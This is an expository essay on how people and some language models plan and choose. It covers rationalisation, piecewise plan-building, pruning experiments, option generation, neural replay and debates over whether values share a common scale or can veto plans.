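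Cushman accepts this as a further benefit, and adds that reasons are often more useful to other people than instructions. If you tell a friend with a peanut allergy to eat some cookies, he may get ill, but if you say you like the peanuts in them, he will know to avoid them. But Cushman doesn't think consistency can be the whole purpose. A company with headquarters in New York and Los Angeles could unify them by moving both to Topeka, but it would do better to move the weaker office to join the stronger one. A person should likewise keep her more reliable beliefs and habits and adjust the others. The theory still needs to explain how people tell which are more reliable. The people who judged the child's safety apparently adjusted the wrong belief.

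The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach argue that habits are a poor example of behaviour that people rationalise. When a habit works, they say, the person already has the belief and desire that explain it, so she has nothing to invent. When it goes wrong, as when she turns on the light in a sleeping baby's room, she says she forgot about the baby rather than inventing a justification. Cushman replies that some habits begin as deliberate actions, but others form because an action has brought rewards, without the person ever having a belief about why it works. This answers the claim that the belief must already be there, but it doesn't show that people rationalise such habits. For that he would need evidence about cases like the tennis player's.

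Other critics think Cushman understates the harm rationalisation can do. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist who ignores her colleagues' criticism and tells herself that they can't understand her original ideas. If she believes this, she may persist until she has ruined her career. Stephen Weinberg, who studies public policy, and the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg describe a worker who saves little for retirement because his older colleagues do the same. If he finds some other reason for saving so little, he may never notice that his colleagues have better pensions. People get little feedback on decisions like these, so they have few chances to discover that a rationalisation was wrong.

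In his reply, Cushman distinguishes two kinds of rationalisation, using terms from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. Self-serving rationalisation makes a person look or feel better and generally worsens her reasoning, while self-benefitting rationalisation extracts useful information and generally improves it. Cushman compares rationalising to a chef's knife, which makes a fight more dangerous but is useful for cooking. He doesn't know whether one mental process produces both kinds or each has its own.

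This distinction lets him accept the critics' examples, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since he could call any harmful case self-serving. Rebecca Saxe, a cognitive scientist, and Daniel Nettle, a behavioural scientist, suggest a way to test it. If the theory is right, training people to rationalise should help them plan, and preventing them from rationalising should make their plans worse. Existing experiments don't help much, because experimenters usually trick people into choices that contain no useful information. Cushman makes this point in reply to critics such as Tom Stafford, who thinks the effects are small.

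### Finding a reason before acting

Several commentators also object that people rationalise before they act. The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine that a newsagent gives a customer called Dana $20 in change instead of $1. Dana tells herself that he is a fool and that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, and she keeps the money. She would think it was wrong if she saw someone else do this. Dana keeps the money because she wants it, but she might have given it back if she hadn't found an excuse.

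Cushman accepts that this happens and extends his theory to cover it. Suppose habit inclines someone towards cake after dinner, but she has reasoned that she has eaten enough and should just have tea. She may then find a new reason for cake, perhaps that it is Lisa's birthday and Lisa would be disappointed if she refused it. Or she may keep her reasons and gradually get into the habit of choosing tea. Cushman thinks that whichever process is more likely to recommend the right action, habit or reasoning, should influence the other.

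Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak found in experiments that people's ratings shift before they reach a verdict, and they also say that most such changes come before the choice. Cushman agrees that people adjust their beliefs, desires and other mental states to fit one another throughout a decision, so his revised theory is no longer about what people do after choosing. If someone needs a reason before she will act, finding one is part of how she decides, even if the reason isn't what makes the action attractive.

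### Choosing what one can make sense of

The philosopher David Velleman gives this need for reasons a much larger role. According to *Moving Stories* (Ward, 2019), he thinks that being an agent means having a drive to act in ways that make sense to oneself. On this view, people choose partly on the basis of what they will be able to explain, rather than only looking for an explanation after they act.

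Velleman illustrates this with Gilbert, an imaginary robot borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that produces a running commentary on its own behaviour. Dennett thinks such a commentary has no effect on what the robot does, but Velleman points out that it could. Suppose Gilbert announces that it is going to the supply closet for batteries, and then one of its subroutines favours staying still to save energy. If Gilbert is designed to keep its behaviour consistent with its commentary, the announcement could lead it to go to the closet anyway. The commentary would then be accurate partly because Gilbert had produced it.

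This could help explain why people stick to their intentions. The woman who has to do an unpleasant job before Friday gains a little each day she puts it off. But if she has told herself she will do it on Monday, putting it off also conflicts with her idea of what she is doing. For Velleman, that is a reason to do the job on Monday, in addition to the value of getting it done.

An action can make sense because it fits the person's beliefs, desires and plans, or because it fits a story in which a feeling arises early and is resolved at the end. Velleman first treated these as the same thing but later separated them. They can favour different choices. If a doctoral student's project is going badly, she might do best to abandon it, but then the years she has spent on it would lead to nothing. Velleman suggests that this is why people often commit what economists call the sunk cost fallacy, continuing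 with failing projects because of what they have already put into them. Ward thinks the ability to understand oneself through stories is more basic, whereas Velleman came to give priority to psychological consistency.

The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that he has no sense of his life as a story. Ward replies on Velleman's behalf that someone can want an emotional resolution without thinking of his life that way. If so, neither Strawson's report nor anyone else's can settle the question, and we need to look at what people choose.

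In their commentary on Cushman, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier cite an experiment in which asking people to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Altay and Mercier conclude that people choose what others around them will accept. The need to give reasons affected these choices, but the participants had to satisfy someone else, whereas Velleman's agents have to satisfy themselves.

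### How the theories fit with planning in fragments

Gazzaniga's interpreter could explain a perfect maximiser's choices as easily as those of someone who took the first workable plan, so his theory is consistent with the fragment account but doesn't support it. However, if a filter removed an option before Ana noticed it, the interpreter could supply the reason she later gave for not choosing it.

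The intuitions Haidt describes could act as filters, since a quick reaction can eliminate a fragment as soon as it comes to mind. What he calls private reflection also resembles Byrnes's gym example, in which a person reacts differently to the same action when she thinks about it differently. But Haidt's theory is about how people judge an act they already have in mind, and doesn't explain how they put a plan together.

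Mercier and Sperber's theory fits best when people plan together. Ana might suggest the hotel and her sister might object to the price, so Ana has to find a better argument or another hotel. The theory also predicts that Ana will be worse at finding flaws in her own plan than in her sister's. Byrnes predicts something similar, but on the grounds that people dislike thoughts that end with their own plan failing.

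Cushman comes closest to describing the early filters of the fragment account. He thinks instinct, habit and norms keep people from even considering most options. People don't think of making coffee in a toaster, or of stealing a car to get to the airport. But in his model, people reason about the remaining options by comparing their expected values, whereas an agent on the fragment account stops at the first workable plan. His theory also suggests how a hidden filter could become an open one. Suppose Ana never thinks of taking a coach, and when someone asks her why, she concludes that coaches are unreliable. She can now check that belief, and if it is wrong she may start to consider coaches.

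On Velleman's view, an agent may reject a fragment because she couldn't make sense of herself if she acted on it. Ana may think of herself as someone who turns up when a friend is ill. She might then reject a video call even if it would be cheap, restful and welcome to her friend. If she later says she went because she isn't the sort of person who just calls, she is giving a reason that helped determine her choice.

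## Evidence on whether plans are built piece by piece

Even if Ana explained accurately why she went to the hospital, we wouldn't know how she put her plan together. Some psychologists study planning by asking people to think aloud while they plan. Others use games in which a computer can calculate the best moves, so people's mistakes give clues about what they failed to consider.

### A day of errands

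Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, asked five people to think aloud while planning errands in a fictional town. The five produced thirty transcripts across six versions of the task. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth analyse one transcript in detail, from a college graduate who had a map of the town in front of him.

In his version it is 11:00 and he has just left a health club. He must collect his car by 5:30, and he would like to see a film. Two cinemas have showings at 1:00, 3:00 and 5:00. He also has ten other errands, including lunch with a friend, medicine for his dog, a fan belt for his refrigerator and fresh vegetables. No one could reasonably expect to finish them all.

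He first sorts the errands into primary and secondary ones. The dog's medicine is primary because it concerns health, and looking at luxury apartments is secondary. Then, without choosing an overall approach, he looks for the errand closest to the health club. The table shows how his plan changes from there.

| What he notices | What he does to the plan |
|---|---|
| Many errands are in the southeast of the town | Decides to head southeast |
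| One of the cinemas is near his car | Moves the film to the end of the day |
| A florist and a restaurant are close by (the experimenter points this out) | Divides the town in two and decides to do the northwest before lunch |
| Vegetables would rot if he carried them all day | Puts off the grocery and goes back to heading southeast |
| A short cut passes the newsstand | Adds a gardening magazine, although it is secondary |
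| The appliance store is far to the north | Goes there next, and adds the pet store because it is on the way |
| He will have nothing to do from 2:00 until the 3:00 film | Decides that vegetables can survive a film after all, and buys them first |

The finished plan includes every errand and gets him to his car at 5:05. It leaves him with 25 minutes to fill before the film, which annoys him. He says he could have allowed more time for lunch, but he doesn't change the plan.

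The transcript supports the claim that people build plans piece by piece. The planner decides how the day will end before he has settled the second stop, and a detail such as a short cut can change which errands he means to do. He never has two complete routes to compare. He also filters out some errands because they are unimportant or far away, or because the food would spoil. However, he gives up his rule about vegetables when following it would add an hour, so the rule isn't a strict filter.

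He also stops at a plan he knows he could improve, but that plan already includes everything on the list and meets the deadline. With so little left to gain, someone who wanted the best possible plan might have stopped there too.

### Specialists and a shared workspace

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth explain this kind of planning by a large number of small mental processes, which they call specialists. Each specialist is a rule with a condition and an action. The specialists don't communicate directly, but they all read from and write to a shared workspace called the blackboard. Planning then proceeds in cycles:

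1. A new entry appears on the blackboard, such as the observation that several errands are close together.
2. Some specialists have conditions that match what is now on the blackboard. One might propose doing those errands as a group, and another might propose going to the nearest one.
3. An executive process picks one of these specialists, for example by favouring those that have only just become relevant.
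4. The chosen specialist writes its decision on the blackboard, which starts the next cycle.

The cycles end when the plan is complete and meets the planner's criteria. One part of the blackboard holds the planned actions. Other parts hold facts about the town, the features a good plan should have, the general approach to the problem, and decisions about where to direct attention. The design comes from Hearsay-II, a computer program for understanding speech. *A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning* (Hayes-Roth, 1981) reports that a simulation with about fifty specialists produced plans and transcripts similar to people's.

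This is close to the fragment account, but Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth were arguing against theories in which a planner first settles the outline and then fills in the details. Such a planner also works in pieces, so the transcripts are better evidence about the order in which people make decisions than about whether they compare whole plans. The model is also so flexible that few transcripts could count against it. With a different executive process, the same specialists could plan strictly from outline to details.

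Thinking aloud also has limits as evidence. People can say only one thing at a time, so even someone who weighed several routes at once would describe them one after another. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth could explain the graduate's first few remarks only by assuming a lot of thinking that he never mentioned. They chose his transcript because it illustrated their points well, although they say it is representative of the thirty. One of his biggest changes of plan also came just after the experimenter interrupted him.

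Later work with the same task gave mixed evidence about when people stop planning. Hayes-Roth found that people took disproportionately longer to plan as the number of errands and possible plans grew, because they kept considering new alternatives throughout the session. Someone who took the first workable plan wouldn't do this. She also found that people underestimate how long errands will take, partly because they want to fit them all in, so their plans can include errands they don't have time for.

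### Cutting off a branch after a loss

A game with fixed payoffs lets researchers test for filtering without relying on what people say. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a game with six boxes on a screen. From each box a player could move to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Most amounts were small, but one move won 140 and a few lost a large amount. Players started in a random box and had to make between two and eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

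The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. When it was 140, players could safely ignore everything that came after it, because some other sequence was always just as good. When it was 70, ignoring what came after it could lower their total, because the win of 140 might come after the loss.

Huys and colleagues modelled a player who thinks through a sequence move by move and may stop at any point. Such a player values a sequence at

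V = r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the amounts won or lost, and p₁ is the chance that the player stops thinking after the first move. Suppose a sequence loses 70 and then wins 140, for a true total of 70. If the chance of stopping after the loss is 0.2, the player values the sequence at −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42. If the chance is 0.6, the value is −14, and the player will avoid a sequence that would have made money.

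For 40 of the 46 players, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Huys and colleagues call this pruning. It was about as strong in the group whose large loss was 70, where it harmed players' results the most, as in the group where it did no harm. They therefore think it is a reflex, and compare it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food.

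Another possible explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The players treated large losses as about 1.4 times as important as large wins. But someone who only exaggerates losses still considers what comes afterwards and would accept a loss for a big enough later win, whereas someone who has stopped thinking ahead doesn't know how big the later win is. Adding pruning improved the model even after Huys and colleagues had allowed for dislike of losses, but adding dislike of losses to their best pruning model did not improve it.

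People sometimes drop a plan fragment because of its value, before finding out what it leads to. Players could get past a large loss at the start of a short sequence, but they tended to avoid the same loss and reward when these came later in a longer sequence. This resembles the cold person on the stairs, who keeps climbing only while thinking of the sweater.

The experiment gives less support to the rest of the fragment account. Every outcome was an amount on a single scale, so the game couldn't test whether several values act as separate filters. The model also assumes that players compare the sequences they haven't pruned instead of taking the first acceptable one. Even a model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of moves, compared with 91% for the best model with pruning.

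### Reusing stored pieces

In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Huys, Lally and colleagues used a similar game to study how people divide up a long sequence of moves. Players mostly split it into shorter parts that ended with the big win. This reduces the planning needed, because five moves with two options each allow 32 sequences, but a player who plans three moves to reach a subgoal and then two more has only 8 + 4 = 12 to consider.

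Players also remembered and reused parts that had worked. Different people came to rely on different sequences, depending on what they happened to do early in the game. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) compares this to travelling on the London Underground. Someone who already knows the way to work may plan a trip to the cinema around that route, while someone who knows a different station will start from there.

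In one example from the game, the best route over five moves earns 70. It wins 140 twice and loses 70 on each of the other three moves, so the running total goes −70, 70, 0, −70, 70. Most players chose a route that earned 60. Pruning would make the best route look bad from its first move. Splitting the sequence at the first big win has a similar effect, because the 60-point route is ahead at that point.

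When players had no useful stored sequence for their current position, they tended to move one box along and try to plan from there. They were acting before they had a complete plan, which the fragment account allows. In Daniel and colleagues' example, they still ended up with the second-best possible route, so their shortcuts did little harm.

The big win was an obvious subgoal, but most situations don't have one. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues studied how 806 people chose subgoals on 30 networks of connected points. People tended to choose points that lie on many of the shortest routes, much as a traveller might first plan how to reach a major station. Correa and colleagues explain this as a compromise between finding a good route and limiting the computation needed to plan it. If they are right, people plan in pieces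 but choose the pieces by a single measure, as in Pollock's theory.

### Which options come to mind

Pruning removes fragments that a person has already thought of, but most possible options never come to mind. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use two kinds of value. One is a stored average of how good an option has been in the past, which is quick to use and determines which options people think of. The other is an estimate of how good an option would be in the present situation, which takes effort, so people calculate it only for the few options they have thought of. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018) had made a similar proposal in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*.

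To separate the two kinds of value, Morris and colleagues told people to imagine they had just had dental surgery. Their doctor had told them to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed a lot of chewing, and they had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Participants then listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and how suitable it was that night.

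The results from 185 people fitted the proposal. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the middle of the scale for general liking and only 13% below it. For suitability that night, 49% were above the middle and 33% below. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as well as suitability did. Across nine experiments with 3,972 people, Morris and colleagues found that stored value mainly governed which options people thought of, and that people then chose among those options by each one's value in the situation.

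If trains have usually worked well for Ana, she will probably think of the train first even when the drivers are on strike, and then reject it. But if she has always disliked coaches, a coach may not occur to her even when it is the best way to travel.

Morris and colleagues also ran simulations to find out when this arrangement is worthwhile. In one, an agent can choose from 1,000 actions and has 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit and performing it takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action chooses perfectly but can act only once. An agent that follows stored values without evaluating anything can act 41 times. An agent that evaluates the five most promising actions each time can act 34 times, and it usually chooses better than the one that relies on stored values alone. In these simulations, the best number of actions to evaluate was between 2 and 12, unless stored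 value was a perfect guide to the present situation.

These experiments support the idea that people filter options by value very early, before they are aware of having any. They don't support the idea that people stop at the first workable option, because people typically reported considering two to four options and would have had no reason to think of more if they had taken the first suitable dish. The dinner experiment also can't show that people put plans together from fragments, because the options were whole dishes.

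The study has other weaknesses. People rated the dishes after choosing, and earlier experiments found that ratings shift towards the chosen option. People also tend to eat their favourite dishes often, so those dishes might come to mind because they are familiar. Morris and colleagues accept that memory, as well as value, influences which options come to mind.

### How much to plan before starting

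An agent with a partial plan has to decide which parts to work out now. *Optimal planning to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trip to the airport. You need to know when to call a car before you leave home, but you can wait until you are through security to find out whether your gate is to the left or the right.

One experiment tested whether people plan only as much as they need to begin. In it, 40 people moved around a grid towards a goal while avoiding squares that carried a penalty. From one corner, 227 different routes were equally good. From another corner the distance was the same, but obstacles left only 27 good routes, so a player had to commit to more of the route before making the first move. People took longer over their first move when they started from the second corner, which fits the idea. But they might have planned a complete route in both cases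 and found the one with obstacles harder, because a delay doesn't show how many steps someone has thought through.

People can also plan only part of the way and rely on habit for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe a planner that imagines a few steps and then uses stored values to estimate what will follow. Under time pressure, people imagine fewer steps. If Ana were in a hurry, she might think only as far as the station near the hospital and assume the rest would work out, because it usually does.

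Some filters depend on probability rather than value. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, younger and older adults steered a spaceship between planets to collect points. Some moves had one likely result and two unlikely ones, and both groups tended to leave the unlikely results out of their planning. A person who plans this way may ignore a small chance of disaster without considering how bad it would be.

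There is also evidence that people sometimes compare complete plans. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people made a series of choices between items arranged in a branching tree. In the model that described their behaviour, complete paths competed with each other, and evidence accumulated until one path won. This is much closer to the textbook picture than to the fragment account, at least when the items are familiar and people can see where each path leads.

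People seem to adjust their effort to the problem when there are too many paths to search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games, in which a chess program estimated how much a player would gain by thinking further in each position. Players spent longer on the positions where thinking helped most, and stronger players did this more. Someone who always played the first acceptable move wouldn't behave like this, unless their standard for an acceptable move became stricter when the stakes were higher.

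Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that researchers in this area mostly infer people's thoughts by fitting models to their choices, and that most of the tasks are simple and quickly learned. In the games with boxes and grids, the experimenters also supplied every possible move, whereas Ana has to think of her own.

### Replay in the brain

Brain recordings are a more direct way to study the steps people and animals imagine. Much of this work concerns the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Some hippocampal cells in rats are normally active only when the rat is in a particular place. But when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells for places further along become active in sequence, as if the rat were running down each possible path. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, these sequences closely match where the rat goes next.

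In people, researchers have found similar sequences using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In some studies the steps were between 40 and 200 milliseconds apart. Using a newer method of analysis, researchers found a slower process that took about 800 milliseconds per step, which is probably closer to what people experience when they think ahead.

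The difference in speed affects how much planning is possible. In a five-move version of the box game, going through all 32 sequences in turn would take more than two minutes at the slower speed but 6.4 seconds at the fastest. If people could use the fast sequences to evaluate options, they would have less need to prune. Researchers don't yet know whether the slow and fast processes have different functions.

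Building a new path differs from imagining a familiar one. To study construction, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, gave people puzzles in which they had to work out how shapes fitted together to form a larger object. Magnetic recordings of brain activity contained rapid sequences that joined the shapes in different ways, each of which amounted to a guess at part of the solution. As people worked on a puzzle, the sequences moved from the shapes that were easy to place to the uncertain ones, and gradually settled on the correct arrangement.

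This is some of the clearest evidence that human brains combine known pieces into something new while solving a problem. But each puzzle had a correct answer, so people had no competing values to satisfy and had to continue until they found it.

### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, so it could in principle produce a text without any plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". If the model were improvising, it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

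The researchers found internal activity associated with the words "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. To check that this activity mattered, they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they also added activity for "green", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although it no longer rhymed. Across a sample of poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

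So the model had chosen the line's ending first and then built the rest to fit. This supports the idea that plans are built piece by piece, and it resembles Byrnes's coconut example, in which a person holds on to the end of a plan while looking for a beginning. It is stronger evidence than a think-aloud transcript because the researchers changed the supposed plan and observed a different result. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and the plan covered just one line.

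In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same poetry task rather than planning ahead. When writing short programs, it sometimes planned ahead and sometimes didn't, even on similar problems. A text that looks planned is therefore weak evidence that the model planned it.

The couplet's last word had to rhyme and also make sense in the line. "Rabbit" and "habit" do both. A harder test would be a line for which the best rhyme made little sense and the most sensible word didn't rhyme. The model might then trade rhyme against sense, or it might reject any word that failed on either.

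## Whether competing values are added up or can each veto a plan

Ana has rated her three plans for friendship, money and rest, but she also needs a rule for using the ratings to choose a plan. She can trade one value against another, or reject any plan that fails on any one value.

| Plan | Friendship | Money | Rest | Total | Any rating below −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and hotel | +5 | −3 | +2 | +4 | Yes, money |
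| Drive there and back | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Video call | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | No |

If Ana adds up the ratings, she takes the train. Suppose instead that a rating below −2 on any value vetoes a plan. The train's rating on money then rules it out. If Ana takes the first surviving plan in the order listed, she drives. If she adds up the ratings of the surviving plans, she makes the call.

A veto is also harder to apply to fragments than to whole plans. We earlier split the first plan's score of −3 into −1 for the train and −2 for the hotel. Neither is below −2, so if Ana checked each fragment separately, she would keep both and end up with a plan that her rule forbids. To avoid this, she has to keep a running total for each value as she adds fragments.

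### The case for a single scale

Adding up Ana's ratings requires a common currency. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) argues that people have one. The currency has to represent how much better one option is than another, so a ranking isn't enough. Byrnes thinks it is nearly a tautology that people do what has positive valence, but Sripada presents the existence of a common currency as a claim about mental mechanisms, which could be false.

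One argument for adding values up is that other ways of storing trade-offs quickly become unmanageable. An agent that cares about 100 kinds of goods could store one value for each. If it instead stored an exchange rate for every pair, it would need 4,950 rates and would have to revise 99 of them whenever one good became less useful.

Sripada also relies on brain imaging. When researchers show people various goods, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increases with the goods' expected value. These regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity helps predict which goods people will choose. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common currency but describe a study that offers striking evidence for it. In that study, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked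 people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

### Whether the brain signal represents value

Almost anything that influences choice will be correlated with value, as Hayden and Niv point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). A better option attracts more attention, for example, and people and animals reach for it more vigorously. A brain region that responded only to attention could therefore appear to represent value.

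Recordings from single neurons give a more specific reason for doubt. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. If the neurons represented what the option was worth, the alternative shouldn't have mattered so much. Hayden and Niv think the neurons may instead reflect which option the animal prefers, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

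In a later experiment, monkeys saw pictures that stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. Researchers could tell from the monkeys' brain activity which amount was on offer. But the neurons might have distinguished the amounts only as different outcomes, as they might distinguish four faces. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, offering two pictures worth 0.05 ml each and checking whether the neurons respond similarly to one picture worth 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

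They also describe how an agent could learn to choose well without storing the value of each action. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The agent strengthens its tendency to repeat an action when the result is better than expected, and weakens it when the result is worse. It may end up always choosing the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those numbers don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

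People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In one experiment, participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the losing option, which they had learned to favour over its original partner, even though the winning option was worth more.

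Sripada replies that an agent that learns this way still needs a common currency during training, because it adds together rewards of different kinds to find out which tendencies to strengthen. That is correct, but the agent may still have nothing to add up when it makes a decision. Sripada accepts this and says the currency can operate either during training or during decisions. The more serious difficulty for Hayden and Niv's alternative is that it requires practice, and Ana has never planned this visit before.

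### Values with no common measure

Walasek and Brown think that many everyday choices involve values that can't be compared on any higher scale. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can easily pick the better researcher or the better teacher. But if it cares about both, they say, there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

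They allow trade-offs between qualities that serve the same value. An outgoing but slightly disorganised candidate might still be the better teacher, because being outgoing and being organised both contribute to teaching.

Walasek and Brown argue that people with a common scale would find it easy to convert pain into money. Part of their evidence against such a scale is that the amount people will pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. But someone with more money may care less about each pound, and Sripada's common currency allows for that.

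If two values have no common measure, a person can choose by one of them alone or count how many values favour each option. Ana would take the train if she counted, because it beats both of the other plans on friendship and rest. Someone who saw her board the train therefore couldn't tell whether she had added or counted.

Counting can also lead to inconsistent choices. Walasek and Brown imagine three flats that differ in location, rent and size:

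- The first beats the second on location and size.
- The second beats the third on location and rent.
- The third beats the first on rent and size.

Someone who compares the flats two at a time and counts wins will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In another example with seven criteria, the first flat is best on three and the second and third on two each, so the first seems the best overall. If the second flat becomes unavailable, the third beats the first on four of the seven criteria. Walasek and Brown think incommensurable values could explain why people in experiments also reverse their preferences when an option appears or disappears.

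Sripada explains such reversals differently. Suppose candidate A has the better personality, B has the better work ethic, and people like them about equally. When a third candidate very similar to A applies, A loses many supporters but B keeps most of theirs. According to multi-attribute decision field theory, people's attention moves at random between the two qualities, and they add up the advantages they notice until one candidate is far enough ahead. B gains whenever people think about work ethic. When people think about personality, A and the newcomer both gain, so those two candidates split the wins. The mind can therefore add values on a single scale and still produce inconsistent choices, though such choices do refute the economist's theory that people behave as if they had one fixed set of utilities.

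### What people have learned and what they read

If all values end up on one scale, it shouldn't matter how a person found out what an option is worth. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* gives the example of choosing between a new film by a favourite director and a film by an unknown director with excellent reviews. Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues (2023), in *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options*, studied such choices in nine experiments. People learned by trial and error how good abstract symbols were, then chose between a symbol and a lottery whose odds they could see. They largely neglected what they had learned about the symbols, even when this cost them money. Garcia and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including that people had learned too little. Hwang and Chung (2025), in *Reproduction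 report of Garcia et al. (2023)*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the main results.

One possible explanation is that people never learned a value for each symbol, only which symbol to pick from each pair. Another is that they had trouble comparing points they had won with odds on a chart. Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025), in *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, tested both explanations in three experiments with 100 people each. The experiments used eight symbols and eleven pie charts, and each choice won or lost one point. For each symbol, the researchers estimated which pie chart people found equally attractive, then compared the chart's odds with the symbol's real odds.

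They summarised the results as a slope. With a slope of 1, people would treat a symbol that wins 90% of the time like a 90% chart and one that wins 10% of the time like a 10% chart. With a slope of 0.5, the charts matching these two symbols would be only 40 percentage points apart, and with a slope of 0, people would ignore what they had learned. The slope was about 0.23 lower when people chose between a symbol and a chart than when they chose between two symbols. The gap was about the same when people had learned about the symbols in every possible pairing, which should have encouraged them to learn a value for each one. The gap was still about 0.15 when the symbols' results had also appeared as pie charts during learning.

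Pioger and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of remembering. They can see the chart, but they have to recall how the symbol performed. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, also use learning and memory to explain a related finding, that people seem to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. If memory is the cause, people might have a common scale but avoid the effort of recalling every value on it. However, *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (2024) found that people's evaluation of an option depends on how they learned about the other one, which is hard to reconcile with each option having a fixed value.

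These experiments are weaker evidence about Ana's problem because every symbol and chart earned participants the same kind of points, so they never had to compare different kinds of goods. The results suggest that people don't give equal weight to information from different sources, but they don't show that people are unable to weigh friendship against money.

### Eliminating options one feature at a time

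In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule for making choices called elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature she wants, rejects every option that lacks it, then picks another feature and continues until one option is left. She doesn't have to add up the values of each option's features. In Tversky's version, the order of the features is partly random, though more important ones are more likely to come first.

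For Ana, the order matters a great deal. Suppose she wants a plan that is cheap, restful and lets her see her friend in person. The drive and the call are cheap, the train and the call are restful, and the train and the drive let her see her friend. Any two of these features leave one plan:

| First two features, in either order | Plan left |
|---|---|
| In person, restful | Train and hotel |
| In person, cheap | Drive |
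| Cheap, restful | Video call |

She never considers the third feature, so if she starts with cost and rest, it makes no difference how much her friend would value a visit.

Tversky's rule also explains why the newcomer took supporters from candidate A but not B. People who think of work ethic first choose B, while those who think of personality first reject B and then divide between the other two. Decision field theory makes much the same prediction by adding up advantages, so we can't use the experiment to distinguish the two rules. We can't distinguish them by watching what people look at either. Hayden and Niv cite studies in which people compared all the options on one feature before moving to the next, but people would also do this if they were adding up advantages as decision field theory describes.

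Sripada concedes that someone using such a rule doesn't choose directly by value, but thinks people choose which rule to use by value, weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. In experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, a model in which people learn the value of each strategy explained their choice of strategy better than three simpler models did. But *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that a single currency probably doesn't settle competition between the brain's decision systems, although some of those systems may use one internally. Even if Sripada is right, Ana could value her spending limit for the time it saves and then apply it without weighing anything against it.

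### Counting violations

The psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell developed a theory in the 1980s that gives vetoes a more limited role. According to their image theory, a person screens a possible plan by checking it against her principles, her existing goals and the plans she is already carrying out. This makes the screening similar to Bratman's compatibility filter, except that it includes principles. She rejects the plan if

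w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > t

Each v is 1 if the plan violates a particular principle, goal or plan and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the importance of that principle, goal or plan, and t is the most she will tolerate. If only one plan survives, she adopts it. If several do, she compares them in some other way, which may include adding up their good and bad points.

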